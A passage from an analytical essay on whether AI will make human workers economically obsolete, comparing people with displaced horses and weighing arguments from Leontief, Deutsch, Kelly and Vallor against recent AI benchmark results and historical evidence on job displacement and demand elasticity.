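These figures leave out the animals that worked in towns. In 1900, 13.2% of American horses did not live on farms or ranches, according to census figures that Roberts reprints in *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*.

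Steam was partly responsible for the long rise in horse numbers. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry these the last few miles. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, quoted in *horse drawn society* (2008), wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". In 1872 the London and South Western Railway was paying £54 17s for the kind of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, a rise of 23%. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, points out that horse transport in Britain, then the most industrialised country in the world, peaked only in the early twentieth century. Even the railway companies kept adding horses. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*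 puts their peak at 27,826 in 1913, more than 80 years after the first steam-hauled passenger lines, and says the last one retired in 1967.

The internal combustion engine ended this arrangement because it was small enough to do the short trips and the field work too. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that American farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules. In England the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under 2 million in 1924. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage did not pay for its feed. This is the cost premise of the obsolescence argument, with the cost of feed as *s*.

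The horse's decline was slower than people often suggest. American farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and another 4.7 million by 1959. The percentages in the table grow because farms lost about the same number each decade from a shrinking herd. The decline from peak to near-disappearance took about forty years, roughly the length of a human career.

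The decline of horses and mules also came in stages. Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that it began with the larger machines, which had needed several animals to pull them. Horses and mules lasted longest at light work such as planting and cultivating, and on small southern cotton and tobacco farms whose owners couldn't afford a tractor. The animals lost most of their work before farms gave them up, and by 1956 two-thirds of the farms that still worked them did so on fewer than ten days a year.

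### Leontief, Jones and the human case

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, applied this history to people in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that steam power had taken over physical effort but made human judgement more valuable, because somebody had to control the machines. Computers would take over the judgement too, so the role of people as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", as the role of horses had. Leontief thought cutting wages would delay this no longer than cutting horses' oats would have delayed their replacement by tractors. Machines can keep improving, but wages and rations can only fall so far.

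Leontief aimed the comparison at the belief that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another, perhaps after retraining. He thought this no more valid as a general rule than the claim that displaced horses must have had some other productive use. His logic seems right. It shows that economists can't deduce from theory that displaced workers will find work, but not that those workers will fail to find it. He also made an exception for creative imagination, "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines", though he thought only a few people could earn a living by it.

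Leontief's less famous but perhaps more useful example is a telephone exchange that handles a constant number of calls while automatic switchboards replace its 1,500 operators. Calls per operator rise every year, become enormous when one operator is left, and are infinite when that operator leaves. George says productivity gains should increase the demand for labour because they make labour more valuable. But in Leontief's exchange, measured productivity rises until nobody works there. A productivity figure alone therefore can't show whether machines have made a worker more valuable or are about to replace them.

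Most economists still rejected the comparison with horses in 2016, though *Jobs threatened by machines*, published that year, described the consensus as starting to weaken. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, revived the comparison in a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025, which he published that December as *Horses*. He says engines got 20% better every decade for 200 years, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. "Progress in engines was steady," he writes. "Equivalence to horses was sudden."

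His dates are wrong. By the USDA count, the fall from 1930 to 1950 was about 60%, and an 88% fall took from 1920 to 1959. His 25 million horses in 1920 also include 5.4 million mules. A more serious problem is that engines made horses more useful for most of the time they were improving, rather than steadily catching up with them. The engine that finally replaced horses was a new kind, so nobody could have predicted the date of the tractor in 1860 by plotting the progress of steam engines.

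Chess, his other example, fits the threshold model better. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points behind an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. Jones says computers gained 50 points a year. At that pace, a computer that starts 800 points behind a grandmaster raises its expected score from about 1% to 9% in the first eight years, and from 9% to 50% in the next eight. *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on his essay, uses the phrase "calibrating to the flat part" for the mistake of watching the slow stretch and assuming the rest will be equally slow. Jones exaggerates here too when he says a grandmaster went from winning 90% of games against a computer to losing 90% in ten years. At 50 points a year, that change takes about fifteen.

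The best evidence in the essay is about Jones's own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions that used to reach Jones had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at about a thousandth of his cost. Cheap answers led people to ask several times as many questions, as George would predict, and Claude answered nearly all of them. Only one task became obsolete, at one company that builds AI. Jones says answering questions was only part of his job, but the example clearly shows demand growing rapidly while the human contribution shrank.

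### How people differ from horses

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied to Leontief in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). They agree with him that endless wants don't guarantee work, noting that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did almost nothing for horses. They think people will do better because people differ from horses in several ways. Each difference bears on a different part of the argument for obsolescence.

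People can retrain, which counts against the premise about new work. Horses also changed jobs, moving from stagecoaches to station yards, but every job they could do involved pulling or carrying, and one kind of engine eventually did both. People can learn a far wider range of work, so machines have to match them at many more tasks. Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted in 2015 that machines would take over from human labour within ten years, partly because no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant worker, and they were right. But retraining helps only while there is still other work for people to do.

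People also buy things, and they sometimes want another person to provide them, which affects the premise about buyers. A farmer who wanted a field ploughed rarely cared whether a horse did it, whereas audiences at a play or a football match have come to see people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this preference for human providers the strongest reason to expect human work to last. People also have some protection as customers, since a company that sells to the public needs a public with money. But if that money has to come from wages, the protection depends on the jobs it is supposed to protect.

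Owning property affects the premise about loss, specifically the loss of income. People, unlike horses, can own shares in a tractor company, and governments can spread the income from ownership more widely. Alaska, for example, pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue ($1,884 each in 2014). But ownership is very uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population generally owns little more than 5% of a society's wealth.

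Voters can act against the loss of both income and influence. Leontief raised this point, joking that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. His serious proposals were shorter working hours and payments to top up wages. Voters could also tax machines, which would alter the cost premise, or require a human in certain jobs, which would create demand for human labor by law. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people who feel ignored can revolt. Anyone who fears political obsolescence will reply that people stand to lose the power to vote and revolt too, so neither is guaranteed to protect them.

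Horses also differ from people in that their owners decided how many there would be. When owners no longer needed horses, they bred fewer and slaughtered many of the rest. Csorba reports that about 49% of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. People are not bred for their work, so a fall in demand for it would not reduce their numbers in this way.

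Owning, voting and revolting mostly matter after people have lost their place in the economy. They are good reasons to think people would fare better than horses if nobody needed their work, but only retraining and human customers give much reason to think anyone will still need it.

### What to infer from a calm period

Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the early 1900s warning against a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The evidence would have looked excellent, because the number of horses and mules on American farms had doubled in the thirty years to 1910, even though the economy was full of engines. Within two decades the number was falling fast. But someone who had predicted the end of the horse when the first railways opened would have been wrong for most of a century, and neither forecaster could have worked out from the number of horses when the decline would come.

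A long period without displacement can make both permanent safety and imminent displacement more likely. Suppose an observer thinks a machine will become cheaper than people in year 5, 10, 15 or 20, or never, and gives each outcome a 20% chance. If nothing has happened after sixteen years, the three early dates are ruled out, and the observer should now give a 50% chance to year 20 and a 50% chance to "never". The chance of permanent safety has risen from 20% to 50%, and so has the chance of displacement within the next five years.

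Steady employment is therefore good evidence that machines are not yet cheaper than people for most paid work, but it reveals little about how close they are. Judging that requires knowing how large the remaining gap in ability and cost is, how fast it is closing, and how much it varies between tasks. Researchers now measure parts of this for AI, for example by the length of the tasks a system can complete.

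Some numbers also change before the total does. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* lists young animals separately. American farms had 1.73 million yearling horses and mules in both 1900 and 1920, although the herd had grown by 17%. That was a faint signal and could have had other causes. By 1930 the signal was unmistakable. The herd had shrunk by a quarter, but the number of yearlings had fallen by two-thirds. Farmers kept working the animals they had and stopped raising new ones. The nearest human equivalent is the hiring of beginners, which can fall for years while total employment barely changes.

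## Whether machines can match every human ability

The case for obsolescence assumes that machines will match every human ability. Some critics object to this assumption in principle, however fast AI improves. The best known are the physicist David Deutsch, the writer Kevin Kelly and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Others accept that machines could match every human ability but doubt that today's systems are close. Tests of AI on real work provide direct evidence of how close they are.

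### People as universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that no mind could surpass the human mind in kind. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer does, given enough time and memory. Such a computer is called universal.
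3. The human brain is universal.
4. So people can think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity".
5. Technology can remove those limitations too, because people can use whatever makes machines think faster to speed up their own thinking.

Computer scientists have accepted the claim about universal machines since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. The claim that all thinking is computation is more controversial, but most people who expect AGI accept it, so they can't easily reject it in this argument.

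Deutsch rejects the idea that AI will be to us as we are to insects. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended by AI* quotes his reply that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something that no computer could supply, he says, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch likens to an appeal to the supernatural.

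This is a useful reply to El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, who write of superintelligence, "At an IQ of 200, we remain competitors. At 1000, we become invisible." Their numbers also mean very little. IQ measures how rare a score is among people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and nobody could calibrate a test for an IQ of 1000. They add that a machine with a million times our problem-solving capacity would leave us with 0.0001% of the total, but this only restates their assumption as a percentage.

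Even if Deutsch is right, machines can still drive down wages. A person can multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper, but if it takes her ten minutes and she earns $30 an hour, the answer costs $5. A phone produces it in less than a millionth of a second for almost nothing. Human computers, who did calculations for a living, lost their jobs to machines even though they could do the same calculations.

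Deutsch would say that technology can make a bookkeeper as fast as a phone. When he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this, Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain (Patel, in *David Deutsch*). Even if it were easy, an employer could buy the accounting machine without the bookkeeper if she needed an equally powerful implant to keep up with it. Her wage would then depend on what she adds to the machine, and Deutsch's argument doesn't establish that she adds anything.

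In the same interview, Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, and asked whether those adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they adopted the culture and habits of thought it requires. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work. Deutsch may be right about what people can learn in principle, but a displaced driver with fifteen years until retirement needs a job he can learn in a year or two.

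Universality also supports the ability premise, because if a brain is a universal computer, then some program can do whatever a brain does. Deutsch draws this conclusion in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He expects somebody to build an AGI one day, although he had seen no sign of one. So he agrees with the ability premise in the long run, at least about thinking.

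He has one argument that could bear on wages. He holds that a creative mind can't also be obedient, and that AGIs would be people with rights, so making them work for us would be slavery. If he is right, employers will have to choose between obedient machines that can't create and creative ones that may refuse the work or ask for pay. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that we could ask a machine for a new melody or a new cure without giving it any wish to walk around or be free. Pinker's reply seems the stronger argument about jobs, because most employers pay people to work on problems that somebody else has chosen.

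### No ladder of intelligence

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the idea of a machine "smarter than humans" is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence is made up of many abilities and can't be ranked on one scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than us. Engineers also have to make trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Kelly concludes that machines will exceed us in many ways but "no one entity will do all we do better".

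Philosophers defend a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine insight with errors that few people would make.

Kelly's point about dimensions is right, but it proves less than he thinks. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon beats the others under any scoring system, so ranking her first doesn't require a single scale. A machine could likewise surpass people in every ability, and Kelly needs the claim about trade-offs to rule that out. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also finds his case unconvincing.

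But different specialised machines together could make people economically obsolete, even if no single machine could do everything. An employer can buy one system to keep the accounts and another to drive the van. Trains, lorries, cars and tractors each took over part of the horse's work. Kelly himself says that machines "as a class" already beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting.

Kelly's argument gives some reason to expect jobs to survive as long as combining specialised machines is expensive. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, people still do a great deal of physical work, partly because most jobs mix several abilities. A plumber drives to the house, asks the owner what happened, finds the leak, reaches behind a boiler and decides whether the pipe is worth saving. Machines can do parts of this better than he can, but nobody has combined those machines into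 one that does the whole job cheaply.

Deutsch expects general machines to beat specialised ones on cost. He told Pinker that manufacturers used to build special circuits to run a washing machine, until universal chips became so cheap that programming one made more sense. Pinker took Kelly's side, saying that nobody wants a single device to fly the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. So far the evidence fits both views. The AI systems that now do best on freelance projects are general, but they use dozens of specialised programs for drawing, video and sound.

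Kelly also says it would be very expensive to make a machine that thinks like a person, since it might need living tissue, and people can already make a person in nine months. This would matter if jobs required human-like thought, but his own example of flight suggests that they often don't, because engineers built useful aircraft without flapping wings.

### What Vallor objects to

Vallor holds a chair in the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine, and why silicon couldn't perform the same computations. Vallor concluded that they disagreed more about people than about AI.

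Vallor says we don't call a cheetah superhuman because it runs faster than us, and that Superman deserves the word because he also loves, grieves and doubts, only more intensely than we do. On his website, Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans "on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Vallor thinks such definitions reduce people to what they produce. Playing with your child is intelligent behaviour, but it isn't a task with an efficient solution and nobody pays you for it.

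This is a good objection to using "superhuman" or "obsolete" to judge what people are worth. It doesn't apply to economic obsolescence, which concerns only what people can sell. A mother may be irreplaceable to her children and still be unable to find a job. OpenAI's definition is too narrow for intelligence but about right for economic obsolescence.

Vallor wants AI to take over mundane administration and help repair infrastructure, work that many people do for a living, so she isn't claiming that AI will leave paid work unaffected. Her argument matters more for how a society should treat people whose work nobody buys. It could also matter for wages if enough customers insist on a nurse or teacher who can feel something.

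### What AI systems can do in 2026

None of the three arguments in principle shows that people will keep an economic advantage, so the premise has to be judged on what machines can actually do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by time horizons. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

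METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at about an hour, meaning that it fails half the tasks of that length. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks that the system fails, and the best systems now fail few of METR's tasks.

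This growth makes one of Kelly's empirical claims outdated. In The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he wrote that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, that no measure of output doubled at regular intervals, and that people therefore had decades to adapt. METR's January table shows horizons doubling about every three months since 2024. Kelly could fairly answer that a horizon for software tasks isn't a measure of intelligence. But his estimate of decades depended on there being no such trend, and there is now one in work that employers pay for.

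Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Tier 4, the top level of the research institute Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best system solved about 5% of them when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problem set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but this can explain only a small part of the rise. However, these problems have definite answers that a computer can check, which is rare in most people's jobs.

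Three newer tests are closer to paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them in February:

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Files supplied | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | Many irrelevant files as well | 30% |
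| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, 3D models and other freelance projects | 29 hours | Only what the project needs | 4% |

AI might have seemed ready to replace most office workers judging by GDPval alone, but hardly able to do anything judging by the Remote Labor Index alone. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so their scores don't show exactly how much harder one kind of work is than another. On GDPval, which OpenAI developed, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the 74% score combines 60% wins and 14% ties. On APEX-Agents, an AI grades the answers against a list of facts, and the tasks were designed to be harder for AI.

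The *Remote Labor Index* is the best of these tests for judging obsolescence, because clients had paid for nearly all of its work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought old projects from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and the finished work. The 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects.

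The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the freelance jobs in its test, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, both give 16.1% for the top score. These results may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

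Some of the increase came from better conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour per project and little of the right software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first systems and scored only about 4%, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

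With a pass rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 is also a long way from replacing freelancers. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in attempts, more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower because most projects finished within the budget, but neither figure includes paying someone to check which projects were acceptable.

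For now, a person has to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older systems matched that of human graders. The AI judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human graders passed it on only 6.3%. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI systems are still bad at using the software needed to do so.

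Research is a harder test because there is no finished example to copy. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Programming was no longer the obstacle, since the agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. These are only two cases, and researchers may be strict judges of a machine's attempt at their own question.

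### Why a high score can go with failure at a job

An employer usually needs a worker to succeed much more than half the time. Suppose a system's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is its horizon. This has the same general shape as METR's curves. With a horizon of 16 hours, the system completes 16-hour tasks half the time and four-hour tasks 80% of the time. It is 95% reliable only on tasks of up to 50 minutes, and 99% reliable only on those of up to about ten minutes. A programmer can use such a system for a day's work if she can test the result and try again, but a pharmacist can't rely on it to check prescriptions if mistakes would come to light only after patients had taken the drugs.

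Errors accumulate over long projects. If a project has 20 stages and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole project, it would need to get each stage right 99.7% of the time. Checking and correcting the work along the way makes this problem much less severe, provided the checker notices the mistakes, which is probably why the second AI helped on the Remote Labor Index.

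On the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, however, AI systems do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game in real time. The center therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for the index. These uneven results are what Kelly's view would lead us to expect, and they're a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will be able to do each occupation.

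Tests also leave out most of what a worker has to find out for herself. The systems in all three tests of paid work get one set of instructions and hand in one result. They never have to ask a client what she wants or learn a colleague's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people, along with work whose success takes time to judge, such as search-engine marketing. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would change office jobs without replacing them. People would do less of the work directly and spend more time assigning it to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

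I would add one qualification on the employer's side: a company doesn't have to automate a job exactly as it stands. 

A business can change a job to suit the machine, by sending every client the same form or selling only the designs that AI does well. Supermarkets, for example, put in self-checkout machines and had customers scan their own shopping instead of building robot cashiers.

### Physical work

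None of these tests involves a robot or covers the physical side of nursing, cooking, cleaning or building. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed physical labour, and OpenAI chose occupations for GDPval in which people do much of their work on a computer. GDPval includes nurses, but only for their computer work.

Driving is probably the physical job in which machines have advanced furthest. By spring 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. But roads have lanes, signs and maps, and a car only has to move without hitting anything, while most manual work involves handling objects, often in places nobody has mapped.

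Homes are much harder for robots. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could guide a robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in, though it still made mistakes. That October, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 household robot from the company 1X. Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a person steering it by remote control the whole time. This suggests that the robot's body was already good enough for some housework, though slow, and that it mainly lacked the software to work alone. Software has been improving fastest, so these 2025 results may soon be out of date.

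For now, the claim that machines can match every human ability is weakest for physical work. A machine that can prove theorems but can't change the sheets on a hospital bed can't do millions of existing jobs.

### Two papers from late 2025

Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, has written on both sides of this question. He and Ben Romdhane suggest in a joint paper that if AI displaces humanity, it will probably do so through "gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction". They admit that they don't know how this would happen and that no evidence has yet confirmed it. They add that this doesn't mean it won't happen, which is true but isn't a reason to expect it.

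El Louadi's solo paper from November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that there is no evidence for the scenarios in which superintelligence destroys humanity or makes it obsolete. It disagrees with the joint paper less than it seems to, since the joint paper also says that nobody has observed an AI improving itself without help. The solo paper makes more checkable claims, and several of them now look wrong.

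El Louadi calls current models "narrow". The joint paper defines narrow AI as systems that do particular tasks well but lack versatility. That label was already doubtful in 2025, and it doesn't fit Fable 5, which can attempt a ring design, an advertisement and a floor plan. Fable 5 isn't an AGI by the joint paper's definition either, because it still fails at most freelance projects.

He also says that progress shows no acceleration. METR's figures contradict this for software, where horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. His own graph couldn't have shown an acceleration, because its line of "observed" progress would be smooth however the models actually performed. He explains that the line comes from putting the growth in computing power into a formula that predicts performance.

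As evidence of diminishing returns, El Louadi notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But once a model gets about 90% of the answers right, it can gain only about ten more points, however much it improves. Scores on FrontierMath, which started much lower, rose by more than 90 points in fourteen months.

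His claim that there are "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement has held up better. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, and Import AI cites AI's progress at writing low-level code for AI chips as a sign of this. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. So El Louadi is still right about full autonomy, but he can no longer say that people supply all the important steps.

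His complaint about lagging revenues is harder to judge. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, about twice the rate at the end of 2025. But companies have greatly increased their spending on data centres, so investors could still lose a lot of money. Such losses would be weak evidence of what the machines can do. Many investors in Britain's railways lost their savings in the 1840s, but the trains kept running.

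El Louadi doubts superintelligence and extinction but takes the threat to people's work seriously. His paper lists the displacement of workers among the risks that are already observable, with more than 300 million jobs "at risk". That figure is for jobs that AI might affect, not jobs that people have lost.

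## Whether new demand creates new human work

If machines took over every job that exists today, people could still earn a living as long as the economy kept creating new jobs for them. Optimists expect this because the amount of work isn't fixed and because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Both points are correct, but neither shows whether people or machines will do the new work.

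### The lump of labour and Jevons's coal

The economist David Schloss described the "lump of labour" in 1891, in writing about workers who held back their output to leave work for others. They assumed that any work one person did left that much less for everyone else. People make the same assumption when they say that each immigrant with a job has taken it from someone else.

Forecasts that count only the jobs machines eliminate are mistaken, because money saved on one thing can be spent on another. Suppose a town spends $10 million a year on laundry, and washing machines cut the bill to $4 million. Some laundry workers lose their jobs, but their customers now have $6 million to spend elsewhere, and somebody has to supply whatever they buy.

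Some warnings about AI invite this mistake. Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, relying partly on estimates from ChatGPT, said automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs. Even if that number were right, it would cover only the jobs people might lose, so subtracting it from today's total to get the number of jobs left assumes a fixed lump of labour.

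William Stanley Jevons made a related point about fuel in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, though some experts hoped they would make its coal last longer. James Watt's engine, he said, had used much less coal than Thomas Newcomen's for the same work, but Britain had gone on to burn far more coal because many more industries found steam power worth buying. "New modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption", he wrote (quoted in UNBC's *Quotes, data and comments*). John Maynard Keynes thought Jevons's wider argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), but economists still use the point about efficiency.

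George applies Jevons's rule to AI and expects, probably rightly, that people will buy much more thinking as it gets cheaper. But as engines improved, Britain used more of the coal they burned, and the growing demand for power did not save the windmill. If AI lets an accountant do twice as much in an hour, her time is like the coal, and customers may buy more of it. If AI does the accounts without her, the computing capacity it runs on is like the coal and she is like the windmill. In that case, Jevons's rule gives a reason to expect more data centres but not more accountants.

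### When cheaper work means more jobs

Even when people still do the work, higher productivity can mean more jobs or fewer. The result depends on the elasticity of demand (*e*), the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose workers become twice as productive and the price halves. If *e* stays constant as the price falls, customers buy 2^*e* times as much. Each unit takes half as much work, so total work is multiplied by 2^*e* × ½, or 2^(*e* − 1).

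| Elasticity *e* | Quantity bought | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

An industry with 100 workers would thus need 141 at an elasticity of 1.5 and 71 at 0.5. Jevons's rule holds when the elasticity, *e*, is above 1.

This calculation is optimistic for workers because it assumes that the price falls as fast as the work per unit. If wages make up only half of the price and the other costs don't change, doubling productivity cuts the price by a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much, and the work needed falls to 77% of what it was. Keeping all the workers would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

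Elasticity also changes over time. The economist James Bessen found that the number of American cotton weavers grew for much of the nineteenth century, even as power looms took over most of the work in making each yard. Cloth had been so expensive that people bought much more as the price fell. Once they had plenty, further price cuts no longer raised sales enough to offset the labor saved, and weaving jobs declined.

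The formula also assumes that people still do some of the work on each unit. Suppose a machine does its part for almost nothing, the price falls in proportion to the human work that remains, and *e* stays at 1.5. Employment is then 1.41 times its original level when the machine does half of the work, 3.2 times when it does 90%, 10 times when it does 99%, and zero when it does all of it. Demand for a real product is unlikely to stay that elastic through a hundredfold fall in price, but the example shows how an occupation can grow quickly until shortly before it disappears.

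### Farms, bookkeepers and travel agents

Farming is the optimists' favourite case. George says it provided roughly a third of American employment in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017. Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, reports that a quarter of American workers in 1870 were farmers and another fifth were hired farm labourers, and that the two groups together now make up barely 1%. Estimates for 1900 are around 40%, so George's "a third" fits a date nearer 1910, but all the sources show a collapse.

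Food is a poor example of Jevons's rule. By George's account, farm output almost tripled, yet farming lost nearly all of its share of employment, since people can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper. The new jobs came from other industries, where people spent the money they saved on food. Farming therefore refutes the idea of a fixed lump of labour, but it also shows that jobs may not multiply in the industry that becomes more productive.

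George concedes that technology "upended the career prospects for the median farmhand". Farmers who owned land could at least sell it. In the cotton-growing South, landowners who bought tractors, and later mechanical pickers, evicted tenants and sharecroppers, many of them Black, who had no land to sell. Everyone who bought food shared the gains. National employment shares don't show how many displaced farmhands found good jobs themselves and in how many families only the children did.

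George's second case is the spreadsheet. He says America lost about a million bookkeepers after VisiCalc and Excel appeared and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. In the same passage he says better computing led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", which contradicts his own figures. If the figures are right, the two occupations together gained about half a million jobs, but the bookkeepers who lost their jobs didn't necessarily become analysts. Most bookkeepers were women, and few employers had required them to have a degree, which financial analysts usually need. A bookkeeper who lost her job at 50 may have benefited little from the growth in financial analysis.

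His third case, travel agents, comes from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000. Their average weekly pay rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, and George concludes that the remaining agents are doing better than ever. They may be, but the average would also rise if the worst-paid agents left. Suppose half of the agents earned 75% of the private-sector average in 2000 and the other half earned 99%, which averages to 87%. If the lower-paid half lost their jobs, the average for the rest would be 99%, without anyone getting a raise relative to other workers.

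George says the travel agents who left found work elsewhere. His evidence is that the share of Americans with a job is about the same as in 2000, after adjusting for age. But travel agents were such a small part of the workforce that this share would look about the same even if none of those who left had found another job.

Researchers have to follow individuals to learn what happened to displaced workers. In a 1993 paper, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan tracked long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s, when their employers were shrinking. Five years or more after leaving, these workers still earned about a quarter less than they otherwise would have. Not all of them had lost their jobs to machines, but the study shows that displaced workers can remain much worse off even when most people have work.

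### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

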